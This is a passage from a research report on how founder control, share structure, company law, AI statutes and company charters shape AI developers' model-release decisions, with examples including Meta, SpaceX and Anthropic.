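Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the premium at listing. The later discount occurred mainly at companies where the wedge had widened. Over the first eight years, insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34% of the equity, while the wedge grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. These results fit both accounts of founder control, with vision mattering early and agency costs later. But Cremers and colleagues accept that strong investor demand may let a company obtain both a high price and extra votes for its founder, without one causing the other.

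Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, a working paper they revised in August 2026, compare companies before and after a change in share structure, using companies that did not change as a control group. A founder's lasting talent cannot explain a change in results, because it was there both before and after. About 230 companies switched to dual-class stock and 350 gave it up between 1971 and 2022. In the year of a switch to dual-class stock, q rose by 0.21 relative to the control group. The gain lasted about five years and had disappeared by the tenth. Patent output also rose, and stayed higher.

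Investors' reactions followed the same pattern. When a company that had been listed for 12 years or less announced dual-class stock, its share price rose by an average of 2.9% beyond what market movements would explain. The average reaction for older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, or slightly negative.

Companies still choose when to switch, and a founder may switch just before a promising investment. Kim and colleagues respond that value and patents followed the same trend in both groups before the change, and that they get a similar estimate using an old difference between stock exchanges' listing rules. The evidence is also old. Since 1994, American exchanges have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes, so many of the switches to dual-class stock must predate the current generation of technology founders.

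By these averages, the premium would have ended years ago for Meta, which listed in 2012, and would just be starting for SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. Neither company is similar enough to the average for this to be a forecast.

Extra votes seem to do less to keep chief executives in office than theory suggests. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies, each compared with two single-class companies. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class ones, but acquisitions accounted for the whole gap. Excluding acquisitions, about 7% of chief executives left each year in both groups. However, the typical dual-class chief executive has far less voting power than Zuckerberg. In another study that Adams and Ferreira review, the chief executive had less than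 a tenth of the votes in nearly 60% of dual-class listings. Aran and her co-authors found no link between turnover and the chief executive's own votes, but 79 companies is a small sample for detecting one.

### Later returns

Dual-class listings have become much more common. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, finds that 37 of the 90 operating companies that listed in the United States in 2025 (41%) had dual-class shares, compared with 10% of all listings since 1980. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Adams and Ferreira put the 2025 share at about 35%, using a sample that excludes some tax-driven share structures.

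Ritter also calculates what investors earned by buying at the end of the first day of trading and holding for three years. The next table gives his averages for companies that listed between 1980 and 2024. The last two columns show returns after subtracting the return on the whole stock market, or on companies of similar size and valuation.

| Type of company | Number | Three-year return | Minus market return | Minus return of similar companies |
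|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

Founders' defenders can point to the first row, which shows that investors in dual-class technology shares did well on average despite having little influence. But Ritter does not adjust for who the founders were, and a few enormous successes can pull up an average of 309 companies. A high return also means only that a company did better than its buyers had expected, not that its share structure was the reason. Outside technology, dual-class companies did only slightly better than comparable single-class ones. Gompers and colleagues found no reliable difference in returns from 1995 to 2002,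 which suggests that share prices already reflected the structure's effects.

### The argument over sunset clauses

If founder control helps young companies and harms old ones, an obvious remedy is a sunset clause, a charter term that ends the extra votes after a set time or event. Cremers and colleagues favour a time limit of at least seven years, because that is when the valuation discount appears in their data. Few founders give up their extra votes unprompted. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies in the study merged their share classes within nine years of listing, and the annual rate was highest between the fourth and sixth years. An earlier version of the paper by Kim and colleagues found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset clause. Most of these clauses took effect only when the founder transferred shares or let their stake fall below a set level, so the founder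 controlled whether they did.

Kim and colleagues now warn that time limits on founders' control can reduce founders' effort. In their model, founders work harder on projects that only they can carry out if they know that shareholders cannot dismiss them once the work is done. As evidence, they report that company value initially fell when companies without a sunset clause merged their share classes, but did not change noticeably at companies with one. They suggest that founders who expected to lose control had put in less effort from the start, so there was less value to lose when the classes merged. This is indirect evidence, since founders who agree to a sunset clause may differ from those who refuse. Adams and Ferreira separately object that founders may respond to restrictions on dual-class stock by raising less money from the public.

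The trigger for ending a founder's extra votes matters a great deal for decisions about AI models. In October 2026, a special committee of Meta's board proposed ending Zuckerberg's extra votes if he died, became disabled, left the company or sold much of his stake. He indicated that he would not support the proposal, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. The clause would not have limited him while he stayed in charge and kept his shares. A seven-year limit would have ended his voting control in 2019, before Meta released the first of its Llama models. Anthropic's founders accepted an event-based clause. They lose their 50.1% of the general votes if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds those votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon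 Musk*.

### What Meta's other shareholders voted for

A controlling shareholder can defeat any proposal, so the published result reveals little about what the other shareholders think. If the controller voted against a proposal, the support among outsiders is

votes in favour / (all votes cast − the controller's votes).

Suppose the controller has 60% of the votes and a proposal gets 28%. Outsiders cast the other 40%, so 70% of their votes (28/40) supported the proposal.

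This shortcut works only if everybody votes. Some outside shareholders never vote, so a controller who always does has a larger share of the votes cast than of all votes. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, Zuckerberg had about 61% of all votes but 69% of those cast for or against a proposal to give every share one vote. The 61% is his whole holding, including shares outside the entities that signed the October consent, which held 56.1%.

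Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1.313 billion votes for equal voting and 3.648 billion against, or 26.5% in favour. Zuckerberg's holding carried 3.419 billion votes. If he cast them all against the proposal, other shareholders cast only 229 million votes against it, and outside support was 85%. Dividing 26.5% by the 39% of votes that Zuckerberg did not hold gives about 68%, which is too low. A post on a personal governance blog, *Meta AGM Results* (2026), subtracts Zuckerberg's votes in the same way for every proposal, and the company's vote totals confirm its results.

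| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Support as counted | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

The adjusted figures assume that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against all four proposals. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Meta does not publish results by share class. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged other shareholders to support the proposal that would have required this disclosure.

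Meta's shareholders have voted every year since 2014 on whether to give each share an equal vote. In 2023, more than half of the votes not controlled by Zuckerberg were in favour, according to Observer's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Voting Stake Renders Shareholders Powerless* (2023). One version of the proposal, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, recommends phasing out the extra votes within seven years, which would amount to a late sunset clause.

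The AI proposals would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes, just as Alphabet's would have without its founders' votes. Support for the proposal on AI data barely changed, from 9.93% of the vote in 2025, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, to 10.2% a year later. Both AI proposals were only requests for a report or an assessment, and neither concerned the release of a model, so a shareholder could reject them and still want more caution. But nothing in the votes suggests that Zuckerberg is holding back investors who would otherwise restrain Meta's AI work.

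Zuckerberg's votes also hid outside shareholders' discontent with one director, John Elkann, who had missed more board and committee meetings than most directors. Elkann received 82.7% of the total vote but, if Zuckerberg supported him, only 44.6% of the outside votes. He would have kept his seat even without Zuckerberg's votes, because there were twelve nominees for twelve seats and shareholders could only vote for a nominee or withhold their votes.

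### Scores for safety practice

Share prices and shareholder votes reflect shareholders' interests, but a release decision also affects people who own no shares, such as the victim of a fraud committed with a published model, or a researcher who could not have afforded a paid one. Whether a founder-controlled company trades at a premium or a discount therefore does not establish whether its releases help or harm the public.

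Scorecards of AI developers are meant to measure conduct more directly. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. A panel of independent experts reviews public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, then grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet's Google DeepMind received a C or C+. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received a D or lower.

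Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the American government from 2023 onwards. They broke eight commitments down into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little above half. The companies did worst on protecting their unreleased model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the scores depend on public disclosure, a careful but secretive company scores badly, and a low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments.

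Of the six developers whose ownership the first section describes, the three with a controlling founder as chief executive (Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) have the lowest index grades. If grades were unrelated to control, these three would have the lowest grades by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six. This pattern would be suggestive if someone had predicted it before seeing the grades.

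The pattern also depends on the definition of founder control. Page and Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, and Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of its general votes, yet both companies are in the upper group. Alibaba has no founder with a majority of the votes, and its grade was as poor as Meta's. The three founder-led companies also differ from the upper group in other ways that could affect their grades. All three have published the weights of major models, and DeepSeek operates under Chinese law and discloses little. The grades are also not fully independent of control, because the panel considers a company's legal structure when it grades governance.

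Six companies are too few for any statistical method to separate these explanations. Adding smaller developers would enlarge the sample, but many of them have never trained a model dangerous enough to give them a reason to restrict it. It would be more informative to follow one developer through a change of control, as Kim and colleagues did with changes in share structure, and check whether its safety practices changed afterwards.

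## Company law and AI law: what a controlling founder must do

If a director objects to a founder's planned release, the company's charter (its founding legal document) and the law of the state where it is incorporated determine the outcome. That state is Delaware for most American frontier developers and Texas for SpaceX. Both states leave product decisions almost entirely to whoever controls the board. Most of the legal rules that apply directly to a release come from newer AI statutes.

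### What a majority holder can do alone

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. Holders of a majority of the votes therefore exercise their power by choosing the board. They elect the directors and can usually remove any or all of them at any time without giving a reason.

Unless the charter forbids it, shareholders can act by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, if they have enough votes to pass the measure at a fully attended meeting. Zuckerberg's entities did this in October 2026. Under the Delaware Code, the company must promptly notify the other shareholders afterwards. *Written Consents* (1989), a law journal note, described the procedure as a weapon in hostile takeovers, where a bidder had to collect signatures from many holders. A founder with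 a majority needs only one signature. But federal securities rules require listed companies to send the other shareholders an information statement at least 20 days before the action takes effect.

Under the Delaware Code, the board must adopt a resolution declaring a charter change advisable before the shareholders can approve it. A founder therefore cannot change the charter over the objections of the sitting directors, but can replace them with directors who agree.

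| Action | Founder's majority vote | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Elect directors | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Remove directors | Usually sufficient | Not needed |
| Change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) | Usually sufficient | Not needed |
| Amend the charter | Needed, sometimes with a separate vote of one class | Must propose the change |
| Merge the company | Needed | Must approve the merger |
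| Dismiss the chief executive | Not sufficient under typical bylaws | Decides |
| Release a model | No vote | Decides or delegates |

Because the board appoints the chief executive, it can dismiss even one who holds most of the votes. The directors of Allegro, a software company, dismissed Eldon Klaassen in 2012 although he was such a chief executive. He sued to get the job back, and also claimed to have removed two directors and filled three board seats by written consent (Laster, 2013, *Klaassen v. Allegro*). The directors succeeded partly because he was slow to use his votes. The court did not reinstate him, because he had gone along with his dismissal for months before challenging it.

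Contracts can also limit a majority holder. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which holders of most of a company's common stock signed a consent replacing its independent director. The director challenged it under the charter, the bylaws and a shareholder agreement, and the court held the consent invalid.

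### Making a board's veto last

If the board of a private company with a standard charter refuses to release a model, a controlling founder who wants it released can sign a consent that day removing the directors who objected, then ask their replacements to approve the release. At a listed company this takes about three weeks, so the board's refusal only delays the release.

A staggered board lengthens the delay. Delaware lets a company divide its directors into as many as three classes and elect one class a year. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. With three equal classes, a founder needs two annual meetings to replace a majority. But the bylaws usually set the number of directors, so a founder who can change the bylaws may be able to enlarge the board and fill the new seats. The charter has to fix the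 board's size to prevent this.

A higher voting threshold for removing directors must also be in the charter. In *Frechter v. Zier*, Vice Chancellor Glasscock struck down a bylaw that required a two-thirds vote to remove directors, because the statute allows a simple majority to do so. Once a charter contains a two-thirds rule, shareholders can repeal it only by the same two-thirds vote. Such a rule would constrain Zuckerberg, whose entities hold 56% of Meta's votes, but not Musk, who holds more than 82% of SpaceX's.

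The most durable arrangement gives someone other than the founder a separate class of shares with the right to elect certain directors. Only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause, and the class votes separately on any charter amendment that would weaken its rights. Anthropic's trust holds such shares. The charter's wording matters, because Delaware courts have allowed companies to eliminate a class's rights through a merger when the charter gave the class a vote only on amendments.

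A charter can also transfer some of the board's authority to another body, or give particular directors more than one vote each. Since 2024, Delaware has expressly allowed a company to promise a shareholder by contract that it will not take a specified action without another person's approval. The legislature passed that rule after a court struck down an agreement that gave Ken Moelis, the founder of an investment bank, approval rights over most of his board's important decisions. Founders have used such contracts to restrain boards, and a non-profit holding a single share could also use one to limit what a founder releases.

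All these protections have to be in place before a dispute, and they need the controlling founder's consent. Investors could demand them when a company needs money, but few would make a veto over releases a condition of investing.

### Duties to other shareholders

A controlling shareholder may generally vote out of self-interest. But when a founder uses control to direct the company, Delaware law imposes fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. Arnold & Porter (2018) describe a 2017 ruling that directors owe their duties to the corporation and to its shareholders collectively, as the people entitled to whatever value remains after other claims. A person defrauded with the help of a published model is not in that group and would have to sue under ordinary liability law.

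How closely a court examines a decision depends mainly on whether there was a conflict of interest. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors without a conflict acted in good faith and on adequate information, and they do not ask whether the decision was wise. When a controller is on both sides of a deal, judges apply the entire fairness standard, and the defendants must show that both the process and the price were fair. Founders therefore have to justify the price when they sell a private company of theirs to the public company they control, but they usually do not have to justify giving away a model that cost billions to train.

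This deference makes sense for most business decisions. A judge can compare the price of a building with its market value, but has no similar way to value a six-month delay or the goodwill of programmers. Shareholders also chose to invest in the founder's strategy. But the deference extends to safety decisions, where the people who bear the risk never chose to invest.

Company law limits a controlling founder even without a deal. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled against the controlling founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, who had adopted a defence against a minority shareholder to preserve the site's public-service culture. Directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot pursue a public purpose for its own sake at shareholders' expense. A founder could therefore lose in court by testifying that publishing a model would help humanity and cost shareholders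 money, but would very probably win by testifying that it would attract engineers and weaken a rival.

Founders also owe a light duty when they use their votes to override a board. In 2019 Eddie Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown, changed its bylaws and removed two directors to block a liquidation plan he thought would destroy value. A Delaware court decided in 2024 that a controller who uses votes this way must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. It found that Lampert had acted reasonably and in good faith, though it awarded other shareholders damages over a later buyout. A founder who sincerely believed in a release could similarly defend replacing the directors who opposed it.

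Directors are most likely to become personally liable for safety failures through the duty of oversight. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Plaintiffs must show bad faith, which is very hard, and the strongest claims involve a failure to monitor compliance with the law. Directors also may not knowingly break the law, even when doing so is profitable. So once a statute requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, directors who ignore the framework could also breach their duty to shareholders. No court has yet applied this reasoning to the release of a frontier model.

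### Delaware's 2025 amendments

In March 2025 Delaware enacted SB 21, which made it easier to protect deals with a controlling shareholder from lawsuits. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents the law as a response to decisions such as *In re Match Group*, which had extended fairness review to more of these deals. Under *Match*, a controller who wanted the lenient business judgment standard needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders.

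Now either approval is enough, unless the deal takes the company private. A committee must have at least two disinterested directors, the power to negotiate and reject the deal, and knowledge of the material facts. A company that obtains neither approval can still defend the deal as fair. A listed company's director who passes the stock exchange's independence tests is now presumed disinterested unless a plaintiff produces substantial and specific facts showing otherwise. Nomination or election by the controller does not by itself rebut the presumption.

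The amendments also define a controlling stockholder as someone who holds a majority of the votes, has a right to choose most directors, or combines at least a third of the votes with managerial authority that gives equivalent power. In 2024 a court treated Musk as controlling Tesla for the purpose of his pay award when he held about 22%, which is below the new minimum. Page and Brin each hold less than a third of Alphabet's votes, so they qualify only if they have an agreement or understanding to act together.

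Under SB 21, a controlling stockholder no longer owes damages for carelessness alone, but is still liable for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law and improper personal benefits. A controller can therefore breach part of the duty that the court described in Lampert's case without owing damages. SB 21 also narrowed the records that shareholders can normally inspect, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board materials, so outsiders may find it harder to learn that a director privately opposed a release.

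Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the energy company Clearway, challenged the amendments after the company bought $117 million of assets from its controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. He argued that the legislature could not take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant fair remedies or extinguish existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026 (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, 2026). Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to put controllers' deals before disinterested directors or shareholders to obtain the protection.

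In *Open for Business*, Bell, Kristy and colleagues (2026) connect the ruling with recent ones that favoured Musk in the Tesla pay case and Moelis in the dispute over his approval rights. They interpret all three as an effort to protect Delaware's reputation with business as some companies leave the state.

The amendments change little for most release decisions, because a founder who published a model out of conviction already faced little risk of a lawsuit before 2025. Shareholders have a better claim when a release benefits something else the founder owns, for instance if a public company gives the founder's private company free early access to a model. The statute covers any act that gives the controller "a financial or other benefit" that other shareholders do not share. A court might read those words to include fame or political influence, but a plaintiff would have to prove that the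 benefit was real and that it came from the release. Under the new rules, approval by two directors could end the case.

### Who may sue in Texas

SpaceX moved to Texas after a Delaware court voided Musk's Tesla pay package, a ruling that a higher court later overturned. Whitehead describes Texas's specialist Business Court as friendly to directors. A 2025 Texas statute that limits derivative suits is the bigger obstacle for a shareholder. In these suits, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually because the directors will not.

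In Delaware, someone who owned a single share when the alleged wrong occurred can bring a derivative suit, subject to some procedural hurdles. Texas now lets a listed company set a minimum holding for plaintiffs of up to 3% of its shares. Tesla, which had also moved to Texas, set its minimum at 3% within days. SpaceX was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion at its listing, according to The Next Web, and at that valuation 3% of its shares would cost $52.5 billion. Only a few of the world's largest investors could meet that minimum, alone or together, and many of them avoid suing companies they invest in.

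Texas has also written the business judgment rule into its statutes for listed companies. A plaintiff must overcome a presumption of good faith and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Texas differs most from Delaware on self-dealing. A shareholder who sued over whether a model was safe enough to release would probably lose in either state, but few such suits would reach a hearing in Texas.

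### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public purpose in its charter. Under the Delaware Code, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company both have this form, while Meta and Alphabet are ordinary corporations.

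The duty is broad but weak. A director satisfies it by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The statute does not rank the three interests or set a minimum for any of them. Directors could therefore delay a model to reduce risk, or release it to pay for safety research, and defend either choice as a reasonable balance. In practice, the duty mainly protects directors who want to be cautious. Shareholders would struggle to win a suit claiming that the company had put safety ahead of profit, and directors would largely avoid the problem that the Craigslist founders had in court.

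Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake would cost $10 billion. Anthropic's listing cut the stake needed to sue it to $2 million, which a small pension fund or a wealthy activist can afford, but did not make a breach easier to prove.

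Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Members of the public, such as a data centre's neighbours or researchers who relied on open models, therefore cannot sue to enforce the balance. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless the charter or bylaws require publication.

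A founder with a majority of the votes can also end a company's status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote to give up this status. Since 2020, a company can do so through an ordinary charter amendment, which needs only a board resolution and a simple majority unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The status therefore restrains a controlling founder only when someone else holds a veto or chooses the board.

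### A licence binds, a plan usually does not

When a company publishes weights under an open licence, it gives permission to use a model that already exists. The terms of Apache 2.0, a common licence for software and open-weight models, make the copyright permission perpetual and irrevocable. A user who downloads the model and follows the terms can keep using it even if the founder later regrets publishing it. The permission also covers people the company has never dealt with, so the founder cannot cancel it by making a deal with one of them.

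The licence also binds users, up to a point. An American appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that a programmer could use copyright law to enforce the conditions of an open-source licence. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since training produces them automatically. If it does not, the company is less able to restrict how outsiders use the model or to stop them from using it. Either way, the law gives a founder little help in undoing an open release.

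A public statement that the next model will also be open is unlikely to be a contract. Courts usually look for definite terms, acceptance, and something given in exchange, and a founder's essay that describes a plan, names no model and leaves room for exceptions has none of these. Developers could argue instead that they reasonably relied on a clear promise and lost money as a result. They would still have to show that the promise was definite, and a court would be more likely to compensate them than to order the company to publish its weights.

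Investors can sue over a statement that misled them, but American securities law protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings. If a founder sincerely held a plan when announcing it, dropping the plan later does not make the announcement false. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive practices, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the agency has opened an investigation into several AI companies. Proving deception about a future release would require evidence of what the founder intended when making the statement. Musk's suit to hold OpenAI to its founding mission failed on procedural grounds in May 2026.

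A company could make openness binding. It could sign a contract with a university, promising to release the weights of a named model by a fixed date in return for research or computing time. It could also publish under a licence whose restrictions expire. Under the Business Source License, which some software companies use, each restricted version becomes open-source software within four years. The licence covers only versions the company has published, and does not oblige the company to publish another.

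### AI statutes that do not depend on votes

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as overseeing developers through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws apply equally to a founder with 82% of the votes and a hired chief executive.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer identifies catastrophic risks, judges whether its safeguards are adequate, and uses those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,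 or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must also publish a report with or before each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers or violations without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. These whistleblower protections are the part of the law most likely to expose a founder who overruled the safety staff, because the people who assessed the model could take their evidence to the attorney general without going through the board.

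Under SB 53, a company chooses its own risk thresholds and may loosen them, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A founder can therefore revise the framework before releasing a model, provided the company discloses the change. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, so a founder with a 13% economic stake would bear at most $130,000 of each.

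New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final law resembles SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature dropped that prohibition, which was the only clause that would have let the state object to a release because the model was too dangerous.

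Illinois's SB 315 is a similar disclosure law. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The opposing argument is that a developer can disclose a danger accurately and still release the model.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its exemptions for open models do not cover models that pose systemic risk.

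The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $200 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $6 billion, and a founder with a 13% stake would bear $780 million of that. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not approve models in advance, and its authority covers only the European market. An order to withdraw a model could not remove copies of weights that users had already downloaded.

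| Rule | Applies from | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Not for being too dangerous |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Not for being too dangerous |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Yes, within the EU |

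The American laws could still change. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to override state AI laws, including a December 2025 executive order that created a federal task force to challenge them in court. None of these measures is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which overlap heavily with what the state laws require.

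In November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text had not appeared. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one business leaders' group wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the beginning of December.

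### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the committee would receive reports from the auditors and from the staff who operate the controls, and would make sure the company fixed any problems.

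The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties or supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, and it does not specify what auditors must test. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with Trump's June order, which established voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. His administration has considered turning the accord into law.

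The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports only that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, which is a softer commitment.

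An independent committee's reports would create a written record, which could make it harder for a founder to claim ignorance of a danger. That record could matter in a suit over the duty of oversight or an investigation into false statements about safety. But the published terms do not give the committee a veto over releases, and at Meta and SpaceX its members would owe their board seats to the founder. A founder who wanted the committee to have real power could write its authority and its members' tenure into the charter, but the accord does not require this.

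## Charters written to limit executives: Anthropic and OpenAI

American AI laws and the White House accord leave release decisions to the developer, so a lasting limit on its executives must come from its own founding documents or from a binding agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted such limits. Anthropic lets a trust choose directors. OpenAI's non-profit foundation chooses every director of the commercial company, and one of its committees can stop a release.

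Anthropic described its arrangements in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, shortly before its listing. The voting rights in the prospectus are legally binding, but the reasons given for them and the assurances that the trustees are independent are the company's own account.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and public investors can buy only Class A. The table is based on descriptions by Lichtenberg and NDTV Profit. The blogger thezvi adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

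| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes | No set end |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None | After fewer than three co-founders have remained members for 90 days |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the trust's directors | None | No set end |
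| N | Amazon, Google, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes | Becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None | When Class F ends |

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

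Selling stock does little to weaken this control. Zuckerberg's entities would lose their majority at Meta after selling about a fifth of their shares, but each of Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of theirs and keep a say over the Class F vote, according to Lichtenberg. Issuing new shares does not dilute the 50.1% either. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through Class A stock, so when all seven agree, they have about 61% of the votes.

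The founders' economic stake is much smaller. Each founder's 3.2% is a percentage of Class A shares only. Anthropic gave its Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million Class N shares, which Lichtenberg puts at about 5% of the company. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so a founder with 240 million owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, and the seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. They would then bear only $20 million of every $1 billion that a decision cost the company, whether the decision was reckless or careful, and would gain little personally from putting profit ahead of safety.

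If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F share splits its votes in the same proportion as the Class A votes. On a yes-or-no question, this can happen only if one of the seven abstains or has left, because seven votes always produce a majority. If six members split three to three and 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also favour it and the proposal passes. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, praises the drafters for letting public investors break the tie.

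The founders' control has no time limit, so it could last for decades. If only three members were left, two of them could direct half of the votes. Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. The trust's share will continue, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

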